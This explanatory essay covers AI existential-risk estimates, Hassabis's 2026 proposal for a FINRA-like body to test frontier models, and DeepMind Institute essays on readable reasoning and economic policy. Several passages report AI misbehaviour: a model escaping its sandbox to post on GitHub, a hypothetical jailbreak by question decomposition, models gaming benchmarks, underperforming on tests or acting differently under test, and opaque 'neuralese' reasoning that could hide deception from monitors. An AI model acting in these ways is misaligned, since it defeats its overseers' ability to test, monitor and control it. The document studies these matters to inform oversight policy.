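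LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is among the best-known sceptics. He told Axios that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Growiec and Prettner add that Field's experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't. Familiarity with AI safety may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

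### Whether such numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all of these figures. They consider the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic, and think that each fails for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but extinction by AI has none. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low number, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems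 that people fear.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists can estimate the odds because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and no tested theory covers either.

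The remaining option is to trust forecasters with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record would prove little. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. To establish from the two forecasters' results that the first is better, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. Experts who have studied the question for months still disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on more ordinary questions, and few participants changed their minds.

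Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for unique events can still be useful for policy. Hickman works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and so has a professional interest in the question. Hickman says one advantage is accountability, because explicit forecasts let others track who has been right about AI progress. This works well for predictions about next year's models but badly for predictions of extinction, because no one would be left to check them if they came true.

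A better reply is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states one. A government that turns down the $10 billion programme, but accepts the other figures in the worked example, is acting as though the risk were below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor make judgments of this kind themselves. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A commenter under the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

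The reply doesn't always hold, because a government might reject the programme if it doubts it would work or thinks the burdens would fall unfairly on a few people. In that case, we can't infer anything about p from its decision. Acting on a probability also doesn't provide evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with legitimacy. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject, and that policies should make sense across a range of possible risks.

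How much this matters depends on what the precaution costs. In the worked example, the threshold of 0.1% is below both medians from the 2022 tournament and every extinction estimate in the table except LeCun's, so most people who disagree about p should still agree about the programme. For a measure with a threshold of 5%, the experts disagree about whether p is high enough to justify it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong.

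Hassabis agrees with the forecasters about the danger, though he shares the critics' view of numbers. His complaint about false precision is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They praise the bluntness of the 2023 extinction statement, which he signed, but strongly reject its content. Calling the risk "probably non-negligible" still means judging that p is probably above some threshold, and he needs grounds for that as much as someone who says "5%" does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also supports him less than it seems to, because it is about public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and he was running such a company when he spoke to Fridman.

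Hassabis could have avoided false precision by giving a wide range. Legg has given 5 to 50%, according to Growiec and Prettner. Even 5% is fifty times the threshold in the worked example.

There are respectable reasons to avoid giving figures in public. Axios observes that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with those odds. But Hassabis's wording also suits someone who wants to keep building AGI while taking moderately burdensome precautions. It commits him to thinking that some precaution is probably worthwhile, but he hasn't said which, so he can support an easy one and refuse a demanding one without contradicting himself. Instead of asking for his p(doom) again, a critic could ask whether he would accept a year's delay that removed a tenth of the risk. With eight billion lives at stake and 1.1 million lost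 to the delay, a yes would imply an estimate above roughly 0.14%.

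## The July 2026 proposal to test models before release

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he posted on X on 14 July 2026, Hassabis asks the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable AI models before their release. Laboratories would submit models voluntarily at first. Later, models might have to pass the tests before laboratories could offer them to Americans. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

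### Why he wants it soon

Hassabis writes that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems if they have enough time, but he thinks a commercial and geopolitical race is leaving them too little. He writes that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that even the experts disagree about what comes next. He calls the time remaining before AGI arrives a "precious window".

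He expects the dangers to come in stages. Frontier models already make cybersecurity harder, nuclear and biological threats may follow soon, and the problem of controlling AI agents that improve themselves is further off. In an interview with Axios on the day of publication, he said that within 18 months, today's hacking capabilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones could be in open-source models that no government controls. That would be about January 2028, earlier than any date in the range he gave for AGI in October, so his case for testing doesn't depend on his being right about AGI.

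As in the Fridman interview, Hassabis reasons from great uncertainty and high stakes to "cautious optimism". In 2026 he also explains what the caution would consist of.

Recent events had made the industry more receptive to Hassabis's proposal. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to restrict its GPT-5.6 model at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". Companies can plan for a test with known rules more easily than for a sudden order, so they had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to support his plan.

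### How FINRA works

Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main jobs as licensing people who sell securities, monitoring each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolving disputes. FINRA's members pay for this work through fees.

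FINRA has much more power than a trade association because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), backs it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how supervised self-regulators like FINRA work. Membership is compulsory, and the rules legally bind members. New rules need government approval, and the SEC can add to or delete parts of the rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

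The standards body would start without most of these powers. While participation remained voluntary, the body would be more like a testing service that laboratories paid for and used when they chose. It would resemble FINRA only if the government later made passing its tests compulsory, and Thomas thinks a full version would need an act of Congress.

Thomas's most practical argument for a self-regulator over a government agency is pay. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom to hire, but it has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly set up self-regulators. On the politics, Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points out that the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime for AI, so an industry-funded body at arm's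 length from the government stood a better chance of approval.

Thomas had already proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. Hassabis gave the idea far more publicity. He told Axios that he had spent months briefing the administration, the heads of other labs and European officials before publishing.

### The steps of the plan

Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis wants substantial funding because the body would have to compete for top engineers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Hassabis doesn't commit to an independent majority in the essay, but he told Axios that independent members should hold one and should include winners of the Turing Award, computing's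 highest prize.

The body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and updating them as AI improves. Any model above the thresholds would qualify, whatever its country of origin, and models below them would be exempt. Thomas would instead begin with training compute. His threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), which only a handful of models on the market exceeded in July. Developers know how much compute they used without running any tests, but this threshold would miss a model that reached dangerous abilities with less training. Hassabis's version measures ability directly, though a developer could escape the rules by making a model underperform on the benchmarks.

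Laboratories would share a qualifying model "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a laboratory that handed over its model three days before launch would still comply. Kahn instead describes the period as at least 30 days.

The body would then test for misuse and loss of control. It would measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other high-risk activities. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, which are government research centres, would help with tests that involved national security. Tests of agents could look for deception and attempts to get past safety guardrails. Hassabis also wants the body to check that developers follow good practice, such as putting a digital watermark in AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning in words that people can read. Readable reasoning gives testers some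 chance of seeing why a model did something.

At first the body would design its tests in consultation with the laboratories, which currently have most of the expertise. It would revise them perhaps every quarter and replace any that had become too easy or out of date. Eventually it would write its own undisclosed tests.

Undisclosed tests are meant to prevent overfitting, which happens when a developer tunes a model to a particular test without improving what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer knows all 200 dangerous requests in a biology test. The developer can train the model to refuse those 200, and it will score perfectly while still answering reworded versions of them. If the developer has never seen the requests, the easiest way to pass is to make the model refuse dangerous biology requests in general.

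Keeping a test secret is harder than writing it. If the body sends its questions to a model running on the laboratory's computers, the laboratory can record them. The body would therefore have to run the model on its own machines or treat each question as disclosed after one use. A laboratory also learns something about the test each time it resubmits a model that failed. Secrecy doesn't stop a model from detecting a test and behaving better during it.

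Hassabis writes that once the assessment proved "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow", and frontier models would have to pass before deployment in the United States. He gives no date and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the AI safety non-profit LawZero, objected to these omissions. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise roadmap to a compulsory system, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Without a roadmap, the voluntary stage could last indefinitely, because the laboratories could always argue that the science wasn't ready.

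### One model's route through the process

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finishes a model called Alder in February and plans to release it on 1 April. Alder scores above the body's thresholds, so it counts as a frontier model, and the laboratory submits it on 2 March, the full 30 days before release. The body's engineers try to use it to break into computer networks. Scientists at a national laboratory check whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Another team gives it long tasks and checks whether it gets around its restrictions or misreports what it has done.

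In the third week, the scientists find that Alder refuses direct questions about a dangerous virus but answers when they break the question into harmless-looking steps. During the voluntary stage, the laboratory can retrain Alder, postpone the launch or launch on 1 April anyway. In the compulsory stage, it couldn't deploy Alder in the United States until the model passed.

Hassabis doesn't say whether the 30 days would start again after, say, two weeks of retraining, whether the body would repeat every test, or where the laboratory could appeal a result it thought was wrong. The body would need new questions for the virus test, since the laboratory might have fixed only Alder's responses to the questions it failed.

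Alder passes and goes on sale in May. In June, outside researchers find another way to extract the same information. Under Hassabis's plan, the laboratory would work with the body to fix this weakness, as it would any critical weakness found after release. He doesn't say whether the body could order the laboratory to withdraw Alder in the meantime.

### What a month of testing can find

A month may be long enough to discover what a model can do, but it is much harder to show that a model will almost never do something. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of tasks, the probability that it behaves well in all of n independent trials is (1 − f)^n, which is about 5% when f is 3/n. So after 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves in fewer than three tasks in 10,000. People could give a popular model millions of tasks a day, and a failure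 rate just below that limit would mean nearly 300 failures per million tasks.

The tester needs about three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million. If each trial takes an hour, the body would have to run about 4,200 copies of the model continuously to finish in 30 days. A rich organisation could do this, which helps explain why Hassabis asks for so much computing power. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way under test. If either assumption fails, running more trials won't help much.

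In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue more broadly that there is no settled science of frontier testing. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They write that benchmarks become too easy, evaluators leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate from one date gives users little information about a system that its developer keeps changing. They would have the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model at one point in time, and admit that its early results are provisional. Hassabis's quarterly revisions would keep the tests current but wouldn't help with a model that changes after it passes.

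The plan's biggest technical weakness is probably that it ties testing to release. A laboratory can use a model internally for months before then, including to build its successor, which is where Hassabis himself expects the problem of control to become most serious. Kahn's newsletter describes a case from the same month in which an unreleased OpenAI model had instructions to post a result on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, but was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then reached GitHub and posted the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A review 30 days before release might have come too late to prevent the incident.

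Thomas would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer uses them. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to promise several years of access, including to internal systems, in the same agreement as their funding, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. Both changes would fit Hassabis's framework but make it considerably more intrusive.

### The slowdown provision

Hassabis writes that the framework "could be ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would make that decision, what evidence would justify it, or whether a lab could refuse.

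Enforcing a slowdown would require different powers from testing models before release. A regulator can stop a company from selling a model without knowing what happens inside its data centres, but to limit development it would have to know what the company is training and with how many chips. Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from that law. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national needs, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects participants from antitrust claims.

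Even with those powers, the body could slow only the laboratories it could regulate. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, American companies would soon press to end the slowdown, and the geopolitical race that Hassabis complains about would give them a strong argument.

The provision helps show how large Hassabis thinks the risk is. A month of testing is a small burden, while a slowdown would delay AI's benefits, so the risk would probably have to be much higher to justify a slowdown. Hassabis wants testing immediately and a slowdown only if it becomes necessary. This fits his description of the risk as "probably non-negligible", and it suggests that in July he didn't think the danger already justified a slowdown. The subject became urgent two months later, when Amodei called for a slowdown.

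### Who would control the testers

The first reactions from other technology companies were warm. According to Kahn, Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. Support from competitors shows that the plan was politically possible, but it is weaker evidence that the plan would restrain them, since most of these people lead companies that the body would oversee.

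Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation would necessarily create conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that was racing ahead regardless of the harm.

FINRA's record gives them some support. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that pay its bills. A former head of enforcement there said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it has a stake in finding misconduct because it advises law firms in securities disputes.

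Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would fund the work of defining a "safe" model only with money from outside the industry, and let AI companies fund only shared testing equipment. Thomas prefers a levy on suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make the body less dependent on any one laboratory.

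Hassabis's main protection against capture is to put independent experts on the board. That would help, but FINRA's board has a public majority and FINRA still faces these complaints. Thomas argues that competition would add pressure, because each laboratory wants strict scrutiny of its rivals. This seems only half right, since the laboratories would also all be happy with tests that everyone passes.

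Capture could also mean rules that are too strict for newcomers. Two days after the essay appeared, Axios noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly don't. Hassabis has a good answer to this, because his plan exempts every model below the frontier. A start-up would come under the rules only once it had built one of the world's most capable models, and a month's testing would then cost little compared with training. The exemption doesn't help open-source developers at the frontier, but he gives them representation on the board.

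### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis says the framework "could apply" to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it.

The American market gives the body some influence over foreign companies, because a Chinese laboratory that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests. Kahn compares this with medicines, where regulators in many countries rely in practice on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. But he says a state could still build a dangerous model for its own military without intending to sell it in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* objects that China has no obvious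 reason to heed an American standards body.

This was already a practical concern. In the week Kahn was weighing the proposal, American investors were reacting to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that nearly equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Thomas would forbid American cloud companies and resellers from offering any version of a foreign closed model that hadn't passed. For open-weight models, he proposes a government registry of tested models, and any company deploying one would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. He admits that determined individuals would get round these rules, but expects the rules to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

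That may be a reasonable way to regulate commerce, but it is poorly suited to the danger Hassabis described to Axios. A terrorist group could download a capable open-weight model and run it without an American cloud contract, and failing a test in the United States wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. The proposal could deal with such models only if their developers agreed to testing before publishing the weights, which would require an international agreement for developers outside the United States.

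Hassabis presents the American body as a "starting point" for shared international standards. He chose the United States for its economic and technical standing, and one country can act sooner than many. In the Fridman interview he had hoped for something like CERN, so this plan is less ambitious but more practical. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of global standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. Altman's alternative, published in the same week, was an international forum, also American-led, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

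### What had come of it by December 2026

Within days of the proposal, the administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the new body under the SEC. Thomas doubted that the SEC was the right choice, because it knows how to supervise self-regulators but can't evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. He would instead build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. That office's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

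Officials drafted an executive order to create the body and circulated it inside the administration, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The laboratories continued without the order. On 15 September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working on an idea that originated with Hassabis. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September they had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies hadn't settled its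 enforcement powers, and it would have no government oversight.

That last change is fundamental because federal supervision gives FINRA's rules legal force and lets someone outside the industry correct them. Without it, the companies would fund and govern their own examiner, and a member that disliked a result could presumably leave. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

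Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Thomas shares part of this concern, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and a private board would be harder to purge. But he would keep a government supervisor above that board, as Hassabis proposed in July.

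The administration stayed with voluntary measures. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary commitments. The commitments include independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball reported the accord under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

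Members of Congress have proposed going further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, in the same week that OpenAI proposed strengthening the Commerce Department's testing office (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). By 4 December there were three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison by the news outlet Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

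| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's essay | industry-funded body under federal oversight | voluntary testing at first, later a condition of US deployment; possible coordinated slowdown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | the companies, without government oversight | standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; enforcement undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Commerce Department regulator | evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
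| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Commerce Department regulator | approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Department regulator, with evaluators inside companies | liability for models' unintended actions; limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff's bill is the closest to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, but it would skip the voluntary trial and let a government regulator decide. The SAFE AI Act would create a legal power to impose the kind of slowdown Hassabis mentioned in half a sentence, and its evaluators inside companies might see a model well before the last 30 days before release. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, only a few months before the earliest date in Hassabis's October forecast for AGI.

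## What the DeepMind Institute is meant to do

The DeepMind Institute is a website for essays on AGI. Its directors hope the essays will start a public debate about how to prepare for the technology. Unlike Congress or a standards body with legal backing, the institute can't forbid a company to release a model. Its usefulness depends on what it publishes and on how free its authors are to disagree with Google, which hopes to make a great deal of money from AGI.

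### Structure and disclaimer

Legg, Manyika and Hassabis are the institute's directors. Legg is also managing editor, which presumably gives him the most say in what it publishes. Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, and the other two also hold senior posts at the company. The essays discuss Google's future products.

The directors invite contributions from Google DeepMind, the rest of Google and the wider research community. Eight people wrote the five pieces published at the launch, and only Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge came from outside Google.

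A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's home page describes the institute as a platform for "creative, deeply informed ideas about a world with AGI". The pieces are "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". The same page opens with the slogan "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field". The essays therefore benefit from DeepMind's reputation, while Google can disown any recommendation in them.

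The home page gives no budget, staff numbers, review process or rules on editorial independence, and neither Constantin nor Curi reports any. The site has one editor and a handful of authors, so it may not need much of a budget. Readers can't tell whether Google's lawyers see a piece before it appears, whether anyone at the company can block it, or whether outside authors are paid.

According to the site's publication data, the essay on economic policy dates from 9 July 2026 and Cave's from 4 September. Since the institute didn't open until 16 September, these are probably the dates when someone created the pages. If so, preparations had begun before Hassabis posted his plan for testing models, and nearly a month before he stepped down as chief executive. The institute also can't have been a hurried response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came only four days before the launch.

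### The argument of the launch essay

Legg, Hassabis and Manyika argue that debate is needed because AGI is near. They expect AI systems to stop failing at basic tasks soon. Legg thinks developers will close the gaps in today's models within one to three years, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026). That article is a Chinese version of *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, Baird's (2026) profile in *The Guardian* of Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind. The profile appeared at the end of June, so Legg's estimate falls between mid-2027 and mid-2029.

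The directors then discuss the dangers of AI, which include cyberattacks and biological risks now and possibly, later, loss of control over systems that improve themselves. The industry is already working toward such systems, and Constantin notes that in August a DeepMind executive linked AI spending to them.

The institute's directors conclude that "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate are required to arrive at a consensus" on how society should respond. The institute exists for this purpose, but expecting debate to produce consensus is the weakest step in the argument. People can debate a question for years without agreeing, and months of study changed few minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The directors expect their own contributors to be more open to changing their views, writing that they "will not always agree, and they will likely change their minds" as new data arrive.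 This relies more on evidence than on discussion, which seems more realistic. Seeing whether a model escapes its operators' control would probably change more minds than reading another essay.

A consensus may not be necessary. A debate would be useful even if it only showed which precautions are easy enough that people would support them however likely they think disaster is. A full consensus might come too late if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, as Hassabis expects.

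Most public information about the institute's purpose comes from the three directors jointly, or from Legg and Manyika. Curi quotes Manyika as saying that humanity "has to be a part of this" and that he doesn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis". Legg told her that science is international, wherever a breakthrough happens. In his interview with the *Financial Times*, Legg also said that Amodei's proposal to slow releases was worth considering. Neither Curi nor Constantin quotes Hassabis separately.

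Manyika's remark is a little awkward for Hassabis, whose standards body would begin as an American institution. Hassabis intends that body to be a first step toward an international one, and if it is, the two positions are compatible. But Manyika's remark, taken literally, implies that other countries should be involved from the beginning.

*Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* calls the institute an in-house think tank and treats it as a new platform for Hassabis's campaign to prepare for AGI. That probably gives him too much credit, since Legg edits it and Hassabis wrote only one of the five launch pieces alone. But his July essay suggests what he would want from it. He says that solving the technical problems would leave "further complex economic and philosophical questions" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He asks what economic models would let everyone thrive in a world without scarcity,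 what values people want to live by, and "what will meaning and purpose be". Two of the launch essays take up these questions, and a third deals with one of the technical problems.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The technical essay is *The case for reasoning transparency*, by the DeepMind safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. They want developers to keep AI systems reasoning in words people can read, so that a monitor can look for scheming and deception.

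Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models write their reasoning down because a single step of computation can take them only so far, a limit researchers call depth. To solve a hard problem, a model writes an intermediate result on a kind of scratchpad, feeds it back in as input and continues from there. The text on the scratchpad is its chain of thought.

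This limit helps whoever is monitoring the model. Suppose a model can carry out 100 operations in sequence before it has to write a word, and working out how to deceive its operators takes 5,000 (both numbers are invented). The model would have to write about 50 words, and a person or another AI reading them might notice the plan. If a new design sent the computation through the same layers 50 times before each word, the model could complete all 5,000 operations without writing anything. Researchers call reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers "neuralese".

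At the start of September, two weeks before the institute opened, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Shah and Dragan answer that the loss of readable reasoning isn't inevitable. According to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026), they want developers and regulators to face the trade-off directly if new architectures make the most powerful systems harder to monitor. One policy they propose would limit the depth of opaque sequential computation, which in the example is the number of operations a model may perform between written words. Another would let developers use less readable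 systems if they could prove that these were just as controllable.

A limit on depth would be relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector could check a model's design without interpreting its reasoning. But the limit would be crude, since it would rule out some designs that might turn out to be safe. It also wouldn't ensure that a model's written reasoning matched what its answer depended on.

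The second policy is fairer to developers but much harder to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to game the benchmarks. Without a reliable test, a regulator would have to reject every opaque model or accept whichever developer argued most persuasively. Until such a test exists, the limit on depth looks like the better rule.

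A limit on opaque computation would have hurt OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors, just as it released Astra, a model that apparently relied on such computation. The timing may suggest a commercial motive, but the argument for a limit is older than Astra. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes et al., 2025) asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect the monitoring of models' reasoning. Shah, Dragan and Legg co-wrote it with others, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper described such monitoring as imperfect, because it misses some misbehaviour, and the opportunity to use it as fragile. In November 2026, *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), in the legal publication *Lawfare*, similarly argued that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

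The rule would also bind Google if it ever wanted to build Gemini the same way. Shah and Dragan can recommend restraint, but under the disclaimer, nobody at the company has to follow their recommendation.

### Economic policy

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies that governments could use if AI disrupts the economy. Julian Jacobs is an economist at Google DeepMind, and Alex Imas is its director of AGI economics. Overall, they argue that society already has the tools to shape what happens.

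They judge each policy by whether it gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare and resilience, would keep working across different economic scenarios, and is feasible for a government to carry out. They conclude that some are more feasible than others.

These criteria can conflict. A retraining programme is fairly easy to set up and gives people some control over their lives, but it would be of little use if AI could also do the jobs they had retrained for. Generous state payments would protect welfare even then, but people who depended entirely on them could no longer bargain by withholding their labour. Someone who cares mainly about poverty could therefore rank the eleven policies very differently from someone who cares mainly about political power.

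A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 interventions in work, welfare and taxation. Its abstract recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, meaning one that would do tolerably well however severe the disruption turns out to be. The scenarios range from mild shocks to a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human labour. The strategy would centre on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

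Under a negative income tax, people whose earnings fall below some level receive money from the tax authority. If the guaranteed minimum is G and the government withdraws a share t of each dollar earned, then someone with wages w receives

payment = G − t·w

until the payment reaches zero at w = G/t. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, the payments stop at $24,000:

| Annual wages | Payment | Total income |
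|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

The scheme suits an uncertain future because its formula ties payments to wages. It pays out little if AI doesn't affect wages, but payments grow automatically if wages collapse, and the government doesn't have to decide whether AI caused the collapse. If human labour had no market value, everyone would receive the full $12,000 and the scheme would become a universal basic income.

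It would be hard to pay for. In that extreme case, covering about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year. Most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages, so this revenue would shrink as the need for it grew. The government would have to tax capital much more heavily, including the profits of whoever owned the AI. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026), an overview for the research group Epoch AI, approaches redistribution from this angle. A tax on AGI profits is an uncomfortable subject for Google, which would have to pay it if its plans succeed.

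The paper's verdicts also call for some caution because they come from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which depends heavily on the criteria and assumptions its designers give the agents. The evaluation can compare policies quickly across many scenarios, but it doesn't supply evidence from people who have lived under those policies. The negative income tax is a reasonable choice on the formula alone, but the ranking of the other 23 interventions deserves less confidence.

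Anthropic takes a different approach in its work on economic policy, sorting ideas into three groups by how disruptive AI turns out to be. Training workers for new jobs and speeding up permits for energy and computing infrastructure belong in nearly every scenario, while more substantial support for displaced workers belongs in scenarios where many people lose jobs or wages. A government following that scheme would have to recognise which scenario it was in and pass the right laws in time. The negative income tax avoids this problem because it needs only one law, passed in advance, but legislators might hesitate to pass it before seeing much disruption.

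### A modest utopianism

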